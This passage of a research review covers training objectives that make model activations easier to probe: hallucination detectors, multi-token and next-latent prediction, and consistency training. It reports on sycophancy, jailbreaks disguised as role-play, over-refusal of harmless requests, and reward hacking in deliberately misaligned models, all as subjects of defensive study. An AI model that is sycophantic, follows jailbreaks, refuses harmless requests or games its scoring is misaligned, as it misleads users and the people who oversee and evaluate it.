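| LoRA, language-modelling loss | 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without regularisation, joint training improves the detector by 0.04 but lowers the model's MMLU score by 7.5 percentage points and makes its answers clearly worse. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 keeps about 90 per cent of the detector's improvement and prevents nearly all of the damage. The win rate of 52.8 per cent is only slightly outside the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the answers improved.

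The language-modelling loss protects the model less reliably than the KL penalty because it rewards confidence in whichever token the training text contains. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.4, and the text contains "Paris". If the adapted model gives "Paris" 0.9, the language-modelling loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0 to 0.23. In the experiments, a larger weight on the language-modelling loss did not consistently reduce the divergence and sometimes increased it. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

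### The claim that joint training made the model more cautious

Obeso and colleagues mention that some LoRA probes with very little regularisation made the model more likely to admit uncertainty. If this effect were reliable, a loss meant only to make errors readable would also have made the model more honest about what it doesn't know. But they call the observation anecdotal and illustrate it with four pairs of answers rather than measuring it.

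In one pair of answers, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B name the wrong referee for a match, but the adapted version adds that it cannot confirm the name. In another, the original answers an anagram with "Lynyrd Skynyrd", whose letters don't fit, while the adapted model says that it can't solve it. The adapted Llama-3.1-8B still cites particular studies of collagen for arthritis, and says only afterwards, in its list of references, that it could not find them.

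The effect appeared only when the head was on the final layer. The main experiments put it about 95 per cent of the way up. This difference may matter because the final activation directly determines the logits, so a change that helps the head read that activation can also change the model's choice of words, without any later layer having to learn to use the information. The examples also used a language-modelling weight of only 0.01. In the main experiments, the win rate at that weight was 34 per cent, so some of the hedging could be a symptom of general damage to the model. Testing the claim would require counting false statements, and doubts about true ones, in both versions' answers to the same prompts.

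The paper does measure a different kind of caution, imposed by a rule outside the model. The rule stops an answer and substitutes "I don't know" when any token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without the rule attempted 76 per cent of the questions and was right on 28 per cent of those. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19 per cent and was right on 50 per cent of those. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10.

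### RAGognizer

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a hallucination detector for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using passages that a search has added to its prompt. A hallucination here is anything the passages don't support, even if it is true.

The RAGognize dataset starts from Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, a cutoff meant to exclude facts the models could have learned in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. The researchers used the questions to build answerable prompts, which include the passage with the answer, and unanswerable prompts, which include only similar passages without it. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B responded to all 4,623 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in the 18,492 responses. One person checked 100 responses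 and largely agreed with the labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95.4 per cent.

The joint loss, with λ set to 1, is

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × detection loss

Both losses cover only the response tokens. The detection loss is the usual readability loss, with a label of 1 for hallucinated tokens. The head is a small three-layer network that takes the activations of the language model's middle layer as input, and its gradient reaches the LoRA adapters below that layer.

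Joint training raised the AUC for detecting hallucinated tokens in Llama-2-7B's middle layer from 0.789 to 0.896, a larger gain than the LoRA probes achieved. Much of the information was again readable before this training. In Qwen3-4B, the main model for the detection tests, training for text generation as well as detection made detection only slightly worse. The AUC was 0.927 with both losses and 0.931 when the researchers removed the output layer and trained for detection alone. The same change raised the AUC from 0.783 to 0.815 in Gemma-3-270M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters.

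Ridder and colleagues also compared detectors across three sets of questions. The AUCs below are for single tokens.

| Detector | RAGognize | RAGTruth | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer, on Qwen3-4B | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.770 |
| LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.764 |
| LettuceDetect, a separate checking model | 0.610 | 0.956 | 0.690 |

RAGognizer has the best average, but it trained on part of RAGognize, just as LettuceDetect trained on part of RAGTruth, and each does best on its own dataset. The LoRA probe also learned a different task, detecting claims that a web search could not confirm. The LoRA probe beat RAGognizer at scoring whole responses on HDM-Bench (0.763 against 0.727) and HaluEval (0.949 against 0.904).

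### Whether the detection loss reduced hallucinations

Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Ridder and colleagues measured how often the trained model hallucinated. As a control, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on reference answers without a detection loss. The refusal rates in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for overall refusals and for each model's accuracy in distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

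| Model | Training | Unanswerable prompts refused | Answerable prompts refused | Responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 36% | 10% | 57.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Joint loss | 87% | 4% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reference answers only | 75% | 58% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 87% | 3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Joint loss | 92% | 1% | 3.6% |

The jointly trained Llama-2-7B refused many more of the unanswerable prompts and fewer of the answerable ones. Qwen3-4B improved much less in absolute terms because it already handled most prompts correctly.

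Ridder and colleagues attribute the drop in Llama-2-7B to the clearer separation of hallucinated and supported tokens in the middle layer. Their control can't establish this, because it changed the training text as well as removing the detection loss. The joint loss also trains the model to imitate the responses in the dataset, some of which came from newer models that may refuse unanswerable prompts more readily. If Llama-2-7B trained on those responses, it could have learned when to refuse from imitation alone. The control also refused more than half of the prompts it could have answered, so comparing against it may overstate the joint loss's benefit.

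Ridder and colleagues report no control run on the same responses with λ = 0 for either model. If the hallucination rate in such a run also fell to about 13 per cent, the detection loss would have contributed nothing to the model's answers. Qwen3-4B also lacked the control with reference answers.

A causal effect is still plausible, because the upper layers have their own adapters and could learn to use a clearer signal from the middle layer. *A Single Direction of Truth* reports that moving activations along a direction that separates hallucinated from faithful text changed how often a model hallucinated. A similar intervention on RAGognizer's middle layer could test whether its answers depend on the signal the head uses.

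The effect on the model's other abilities is also unknown. Llama-2-7B's share of well-formed responses fell only from 99.9 to 98.4 per cent, but Ridder and colleagues did not test the models on unrelated tasks. RAGognizer has no KL penalty, but its language-modelling loss may help preserve these abilities. The LoRA probe trained with equal weight on this loss and the probe loss kept its accuracy on MMLU, although its win rate was slightly below 50 per cent.

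### Existing knowledge or a new classification

A good detector may be reading a judgement the model had already formed, or it may have learned from the labels which kinds of phrase tend to be false. For example, exact page numbers in references to obscure papers are often wrong, and a detector can learn this without any information about the particular paper. This pattern also holds for new prompts, so a high AUC on held-out data is compatible with either explanation.

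The probe's score on the unchanged model limits how much the adapters can have contributed. On LongFact, they can account for at most the last 0.04 of AUC. But the linear probe also learned from labels, and it could have combined existing features such as "this is a citation" and "this topic is obscure".

Some results favour the view that the probes read knowledge the model already has, rather than learning a new classification from the labels. The LoRA probes were trained on entities but also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which suggests a more general signal of error or uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination. Their replies had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the models with LoRA to reply correctly helped only slightly. If the labels were enough to teach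 a new classification, this fine-tuning should have worked better. The comparison is inexact, though, because the model judged whole sentences after finishing the answer, while the LoRA probe reads the activations at each token.

The errors in the labels point the other way. Suppose that a fifth of a model's entities are false and that the labeller makes mistakes at the rates measured on Wikipedia text. Of 1,000 entities, it would correctly mark 161 as hallucinated and wrongly mark another 126. A detector that tracked the truth perfectly would rank the 161 above every supported entity but could not distinguish the 126 from them. Its AUC against these labels would be about 0.78:

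(161 × 1 + 126 × 0.5) / 287 ≈ 0.78

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 would then have to be predicting some of the labeller's mistakes. If half of the entities were false, however, the limit would be 0.92, and a detector could reach 0.90 without predicting any. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that these detectors predict the labeller's mistakes, but it shows how much a detector could gain by reproducing them, as the human simulator does. This is a realistic possibility because the labeller is instructed to mark obscure claims as "insufficient information" if it can't confirm them, so a detector gains by treating obscurity as a sign of error. The TriviaQA labels are less open to this objection because they come from known answers, and the LoRA probe improved on the linear probe there too.

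Obeso and colleagues also found that a LoRA probe built on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's answers, with an AUC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. The probe therefore gets most of its signal without access to the writing model's internal uncertainty. That signal could still come from the reading model's own factual knowledge. Probes on larger models perform better, which is consistent with this explanation, but those probes also had more trainable parameters.

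In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this check on unchanged models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the activation at the end of the question from either that model or another one. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed also predicted success for the other.

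When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage closed about 5 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC, and it was absent in mathematics. The 5 per cent figure may overstate the advantage, because on these questions any sign that the other model itself succeeded leads to the wrong prediction. The result suggests that probes for correctness mostly detect how hard a question is, and to a small extent what the particular model remembers.

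It would also help to know which errors a detector catches. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations that occur despite the model having the relevant knowledge from those that occur because the knowledge is missing. A detector that compares a statement with a stored fact can catch only the first kind, while one that responds to obscurity or uncertainty could also catch the second.

A more direct control would vary the model's knowledge and keep everything else the same. A researcher could take two copies of a model, teach one of them a set of invented facts, and train a detector jointly with each copy, using the same labels for other facts. Both detectors would then be tested on true and false statements about the invented facts. Both could use the wording, so a higher AUC for the copy that had learned the facts would have to come from knowledge it had before the detector training. Linear probes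 fitted to the two copies before the joint training would show whether that training had made this knowledge easier to read. Neither Obeso and colleagues nor Ridder and colleagues ran this kind of experiment.

For RAGognizer, the relevant information is in the prompt, so a simpler control would be to score the same response with and without the supporting passage. A detector that had only learned which phrases look suspicious would give similar scores in both cases. A related test suggests that RAGognizer uses the passage. On questions about popular topics, its AUC for whole responses was 0.94 when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, but 0.69 when there was no passage. The head therefore seems mainly to compare the response with the passage, and is much less able to read what the model learned in training.

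## Objectives that improve readability without labels for the facts

RECAP needs a list of words to predict, and the hallucination detectors need labels for thousands of claims. A more general approach is to give the model a harder prediction task, in the hope that it will keep more information in its activations, including facts nobody has listed. Researchers have mainly tried this by making the model predict further ahead than the next token. The text supplies the targets, so training needs no labels. Labels are still needed afterwards to fit a probe and test whether a particular fact has become more readable.

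### Predicting several tokens at once

Suppose an agent is walking through a maze and a model reads a record of the walls around it. The agent is on one of two squares that look the same. One step east of either square is a plain corridor. Two steps east is a dead end from the first square and a junction from the second. The model can predict the next observation without knowing which square the agent is on, but it needs to know the square to predict the one after that. If the two squares are equally likely, telling them apart can reduce the model's average loss on that second prediction from at least 0.69 to zero.

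Next-token training requires the same distinction, but one step later. By then the model can compute the position from the route using attention, the mechanism by which a transformer retrieves information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the first square never has to contain the position.

Multi-token prediction demands the information earlier. In the version by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, n output heads read the same activation, and each predicts a different one of the next n tokens. Training minimises

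loss = −[log P(x₁ | h) + log P(x₂ | h) + … + log P(xₙ | h)]

where x₁ is the next token, x₂ the one after it, and so on. The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss. After training, the developer can discard all the heads except the first.

Gloeckle and colleagues also explain the effect in terms of information. Let A be the next token and B the one after it. Then

H(A) + H(B) = H(A | B) + 2 I(A; B) + H(B | A)

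where H measures uncertainty and I(A; B) is the information that the two tokens share. Next-token prediction at this position involves only H(A), which contains I(A; B) once. Predicting both tokens counts it twice, so training puts more weight on whatever matters for the text that follows.

Gloeckle and colleagues mainly tested whether predicting several tokens at once made models more capable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict four tokens solved 33.8 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 30.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. On multiple-choice questions in ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the model slightly worse.

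### What next-token training already provides

Ordinary training can also produce activations that track hidden variables. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by processes with known hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would hold a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. The paper found that a linear map could recover these probabilities from the transformers' activations, which also contained information about the whole future of the sequence.

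*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines why this happens in transformers trained on the board game Othello, among other examples. One reason is pre-caching. The loss on a later token sends a gradient back through attention to earlier activations, which trains the model to compute things there that it will use later. Another reason is that the model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one token also happens at others.

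However, a high probe score does not necessarily mean that training produced the information. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X fitted a linear probe for the belief states of a process with four hidden states. In the easiest condition, the probe explained 92.5 per cent of the variance. But a probe on an untrained transformer was almost as accurate, and one that read only the last four tokens was slightly more accurate. A convincing test of a new objective therefore needs a trained baseline and a hidden variable that recent tokens don't reveal.

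### Next-latent prediction

Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, trains the model to predict its own next hidden state instead of more tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that takes the final-layer activation hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and outputs an estimate of the next activation:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

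In its simplest form, the training loss is

total loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × distance(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ × KL(P(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ P(· | ĥₜ₊₁))

The distance is close to the squared error for small errors and grows more slowly for large ones. The KL term compares the token probabilities the model would output from the real activation with those from the estimate. The small network can also apply f repeatedly to predict up to d steps ahead, in which case both extra terms are averaged over the d steps. Ordinary text generation after training does not use the small network.

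The gradient from the extra terms flows through hₜ and the small network but not through hₜ₊₁, which serves as a fixed target. Otherwise, training could reduce the distance by making all the activations alike, a form of the representation collapse that Dingeto encountered. The next-token loss already discourages this, since identical activations would give identical predictions, but Teoh and colleagues got better results with the fixed target.

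If a model perfectly minimises both the next-token loss and the prediction error, hₜ provably contains everything in the preceding text that helps to predict the rest. The model can get the probabilities of the next token from hₜ. Given hₜ and that token, f produces hₜ₊₁, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the text. None of these steps uses the preceding text directly, so hₜ must already contain whatever the later predictions need. The next-token loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens.

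The theorem holds even for d = 1, but it guarantees only that the information is present, not that a linear probe can read it. It also doesn't cover facts that don't affect later text.

### A hidden position in a grid

The most direct test of readability is an experiment from an August 2026 forum post. Small transformers navigated a grid, receiving only the nearby walls and their own moves as input, never their absolute position, so they had to combine observations over many steps to work out where they were. The author trained one model on next-token prediction alone, one with NextLat and two with versions of multi-token prediction, then froze all four and fitted linear probes for the exact position.

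Decodability rose from about 0.71 in the ordinary model to about 0.95 in the models trained to predict ahead. A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the missing information about the ordinary model's position from its activations, so that information was probably absent rather than stored in a form that is hard to read. If so, training to predict ahead helped mainly by making the models keep this information in their activations, as the argument about attention predicts. The ordinary model could still have computed its position from earlier tokens when needed.

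The gap was wider in models four times as large, because a linear probe recovered the position less accurately from the larger ordinary model. This is some evidence that the advantage is not limited to very small models, though an experiment by Gloeckle and colleagues gives reason to worry that it might be. They tested whether models could complete a two-token name that had already appeared in a story. Predicting two tokens helped greatly in models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million because ordinary training had taught the larger models the same skill.

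All the predict-ahead objectives in the grid did about equally well. NextLat produced the most compressed representation, but this did not make a probe more reliable or reduce the number of dimensions it needed. The probe that needed the fewest dimensions was on the model with the most spread-out representation.

The improvement depends heavily on the task. In earlier designs, the current input revealed the variable of interest, and ordinary models did as well as the others. The improvement should therefore be largest for information that depends on history, such as whether a user withdrew permission for an action earlier in a conversation. The post suggests testing this in a simulated environment where models use tools. This post on toy models is the only evidence so far, and it does not address deception or hidden goals.

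### Mixed results on larger tasks

Teoh and colleagues found larger differences between the objectives. They trained models on routes through Manhattan and measured how well each model had learned the street map. Every model always chose a legal next turn when given a real route. The table shows results from harder tests, including how often a model continued the same way when two different routes had reached the same place and had the same final destination.

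| Objective | Valid new routes | Valid routes after random detours | Same continuation from the same place | Effective dimensions of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85% | 65% | 160 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95% | 64% | 58 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87% | 32% | 216 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95% | 71% | 53 |

Joint multi-token prediction, which predicts the next several tokens together instead of separately, did much worse than ordinary training in the last two columns. Training a model to predict further ahead therefore does not always make its activations more orderly.

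The differences were clearer on short children's stories. Teoh and colleagues froze each model and fitted 20 linear probes, one for each of the next 20 tokens. Probes on both kinds of multi-token model predicted the next token less well than probes on the ordinary model, and their performance fell sharply at longer distances. Probes on NextLat models matched those on the ordinary model for the next token and did best further ahead. One possible reason the grid gave a different result is that a few more steps through a maze reveal a lot about the agent's position, so predicting a few tokens is enough, whereas an event in a story may not matter again until much later.

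*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that multi-token prediction can also blur distinctions, because it makes the activations of different histories more similar when they lead to the same later token. On random graphs, activations with different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 after next-token training and 0.23 after training to predict two tokens.

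In a smaller example, they trained a linear model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Because both C and D lead to E, training the model to predict two steps also strengthened the connection from A to D, even though that connection never appeared in the data. Their remedy, like NextLat, trains the model's predictions to match its actual later hidden states. A probe could have trouble distinguishing two situations that need different labels but have similar futures. The grid avoided this problem because different positions usually lead to different observations.

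In models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised perplexity on held-out real text by about 3 per cent, and multi-token prediction raised it by 4 to 5 per cent. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks barely changed. Teoh and colleagues did not study how NextLat organises its representations, so it is unclear whether facts became easier to read from the activations of these larger models.

### Truth as a hidden variable

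A position affects what the agent will see next. Whether a statement is true can similarly affect later text, since false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, checked this in news articles with labelled events. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

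They then trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, both were random. A model that detects whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. With a very large number of possible attributes, its loss on that token falls by

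−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether a sequence is true is 0.69 nats if half of the sequences are true, and 0.06 nats if 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, the models, trained only with the next-token loss, first memorised the facts and later developed a linear distinction between true and false sequences.

NextLat and multi-token prediction can differ on these sequences. After the first attribute, a multi-token head has to predict the second attribute without the second subject as input. Every attribute is then equally likely whether the sequence is true or false, so information about its truth doesn't improve the head's prediction. NextLat does take the second subject as input when it predicts the next hidden state. If that state records whether the sequence is true, the state before it must record this too. In ordinary text, successive subjects are related, so multi-token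 prediction might still help.

However, "true" in this experiment means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the training data, so a misconception repeated in most of the text would count as true. An objective that improves the prediction of human writing encourages a model to represent what people believe and will say, which is the information a human simulator uses. It encourages a separate representation of the truth only where the truth helps to predict the text.

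### Fine-tuning on imperfect labels

An older experiment used unreliable labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies whether a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's answers, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. One comparison tested whether this training also made the right answers easier to read from the strong model's final activations. The accuracies are averages over several language tasks.

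| Training of the strong model | How it was tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Linear probe fitted with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on the weak model's labels | Linear probe fitted with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | The model's own answers | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the weak labels closed 60 per cent of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the answers of the model fine-tuned on weak labels, so the activations contained correct information that was missing from the answers. Training on labels with errors had made the concept itself, not just the errors, more linearly accessible.

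The output layer is linear, so fine-tuning has to make the labels linearly readable in the final activation. Most of the information may already have been readable in the middle layers and only moved to the end. The comparison covered only the final layer, so it cannot rule this out. The researchers also warn that a strong model might imitate human supervisors' mistakes more easily than those of a weak model, because the strong model was trained on so much human writing. Fine-tuning on human labels would then carry the same risk as training RECAP's heads on them.

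The same researchers also tried a version without labels. Before training a model to predict which of several chatbot responses people preferred, they fine-tuned it on all the responses with the language-modelling loss, ignoring the preferences. With this step, the share of the gap between weak and strong supervision that the model recovered rose by about 10 to 20 per cent. They hoped the fine-tuning would make the relevant concept more prominent inside the model, but their evidence came from the model's judgements, not from probes. Some of the responses may also have come from stronger models, which could account for part of the improvement.

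## Training activations toward a chosen target

NextLat trains a model to make its next hidden state predictable, but it doesn't specify what that state should be. Two other methods set a target for the activations. In activation consistency training, the target is the model's own activations on a simpler prompt. In truth-vector fine-tuning, it is the model's original activations, shifted in a direction associated with true statements. Neither loss contains a probe, although the truth vector comes from one.

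### Matching the prompt without the cue

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied two ways extra text in a prompt can spoil a model's answer. In sycophancy, the model adopts a user's wrong opinion on a question it would otherwise get right. In a jailbreak, it grants a harmful request because the user has disguised it, for example as role-play. The model often behaves well without the extra text, so its behaviour on this clean prompt can serve as the target for the wrapped prompt, which includes the extra text.

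An earlier method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches the outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the activations instead:

ACT loss = average over tokens t and layers l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(clean)‖²

Here h⁰ is the model's activation before training began. As in NextLat, the gradient doesn't flow through the target. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the model treat the clean prompt more like the wrapped one.

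Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. The loss covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share, here the question and its options. Their activations differ between the prompts because attention carries information from the user's remark into them in the wrapped prompt. If one layer's activation at the last token is (2, −1) for the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) for the wrapped one, the squared distance is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. A gradient descent step moves the wrapped prompt's activation towards the clean prompt's.

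If the loss reached zero, the activations on the matched tokens would contain no information about the user's opinion, so any probe would give the same readings on them in both prompts. The model could still follow the opinion, because the loss doesn't cover the user's remark and the tokens of the answer can attend to it directly. Irpan and colleagues also tried to match every token position, but training became unstable. When a jailbreak adds text at the end of the prompt, the ending shared by the two prompts can be as short as a single end-of-sequence token, although ACT still gave some protection against such jailbreaks.

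Before training, the researchers simulated a model with an ACT loss of zero by copying the clean activations into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, copying them at all layers raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying them at layer 20 alone raised it to 65 per cent.

Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake. Gemma 2 2B answers 61 per cent of these questions correctly without a suggestion. If the user suggests one of the three wrong options at random, a model with that accuracy that ignored the suggestion would pick that option 13 per cent of the time and avoid it the other 87 per cent. Copying the activations therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

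### Sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice training questions from three existing sets and added a user's preference for a wrong answer. They measured sycophancy by testing the models on MMLU questions with a user's wrong suggestion added, and accuracy by testing them on MMLU without it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed by its MMLU accuracy without the suggestion.

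| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on the four Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ACT achieved only about 40 per cent of the improvement from copying the activations, so training got the model only part of the way to its target. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, ACT made no clear difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while BCT reduced sycophancy slightly. The paper's summary, that the methods reduce sycophancy equally well, fits the Gemma models better than Gemini.

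ACT slightly raised MMLU accuracy in three models, although it trains only on prompts, not answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant text may help the model focus on what is relevant, or that ACT may prepare it for multiple-choice questions.

### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts per model, keeping only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbroken version. They tested the trained models on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. Each cell in the table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded, followed by the average percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

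| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

BCT defended every model better than ACT did, but it also made every model refuse more harmless requests. ACT barely affected these refusals in the Gemma models. In Gemini, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 5.5 points with ACT, mostly because the model answered 70 instead of 77 of the 86 prompts in one test set, a difference within the margin of error.

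The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much BCT reduces helpfulness. The researchers chose one run per method using a score that weighed safety against helpfulness, and some milder BCT runs on Gemini lost less helpfulness but improved safety less. The researchers also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally add to prevent excessive refusals.

### Why matching activations was not better

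ACT was at best slightly better than BCT, and it was clearly worse against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too difficult to train or to work much better than BCT, because it constrains the model's computation more closely.

Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT made its answers more consistent but moved its activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to resist a cue without learning to represent the two prompts alike. ACT moved the activations closer together but barely raised the model's probability of producing the exact answers that BCT trains it to give. Applying both losses to Gemini gave almost the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had a weight of only 0.0001 and BCT's gradient dominated.

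*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* supports this distinction. It introduces versions of the method that match the outputs of a layer's attention or feed-forward network. Methods that match internal states produced similar changes in the middle layers, while matching the model's outputs had a different effect.

Both losses also treat the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as correct. If the model represents a wrong answer as correct, ACT trains it to keep that representation even when the user correctly disagrees. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered the jailbreak data. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. Overall, the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is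 scored, but increased sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, includes ACT and BCT among the seven.

### From steering to training with a truth vector

ACT needs a clean prompt for every wrapped one. A truth vector can supply a target without such pairs, because it is a single direction that researchers can add to any activation. Li and colleagues popularised the idea in 2023 with inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations, but not its weights, while it generates text. They fitted a truth probe to each attention head (a part of a layer that fetches information from other tokens) and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. At every new token, they shifted those heads' outputs along the truth direction.

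The method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on TruthfulQA. Stronger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful. Li and colleagues also fitted a second probe at right angles to the first, which also did better than chance. A single direction therefore does not capture everything the model represents about truth.

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, and that adding or removing a direction can control the corresponding behaviour. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, used such directions as training targets. Llama-2-13b-chat was fine-tuned with a loss that had two terms, one that increased the cosine similarity between its activations and an honesty vector, and an ordinary loss on the output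 tokens. This had a stronger effect than adding the vector while the model generated text, and it generalised better than training on the tokens alone.

### Adding truth to hazardous texts

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a truth vector for a different purpose: unlearning, which tries to make a model lose access to dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology and cybersecurity. A common unlearning method pushes the activations on dangerous texts towards a random vector, so that later layers can't use them. Dang and colleagues tested the effect of using a meaningful vector, such as a truth vector, instead of a random one.

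To make the truth vector v, they fitted a linear probe at layer 7 to separate true from false answers in half of TruthfulQA, then scaled its weights to length 1. They fine-tuned the model to minimise

total loss = average of ‖h − (h⁰ + cv)‖² on hazardous texts + α × average of ‖h − h⁰‖² on ordinary texts

where h⁰ is again the original model's activation, c sets the size of the shift, and α sets how strongly the training preserves ordinary activations. If h⁰ is (1, 2), v is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, the target on a hazardous text is (4, 6). On an ordinary text, it remains (1, 2). Dang and colleagues used an α of 1,200, with c at 14 for Zephyr-7B and 19 for Mistral-7B.

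The target is the same whether a text is true or false. Training should move the activations of every hazardous text by the same amount in the same direction, which would raise all of a linear truth probe's scores on these texts equally. The probe's AUC would stay the same, but its old cut-off would be too low. Even if the training worked perfectly, it would not make truth easier to read from these activations.

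The loss also doesn't include the TruthfulQA questions, so any effect on those answers must be a side effect of the weight changes from training on the hazardous texts. The table shows the changes in TruthfulQA scores, in points, and the models' accuracy on MMLU and on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Vector | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
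| Zephyr-7B | No training | – | – | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | +2.0 | +0.1 | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | Truth | +5.3 | +6.6 | 54.9% | 28.2% |
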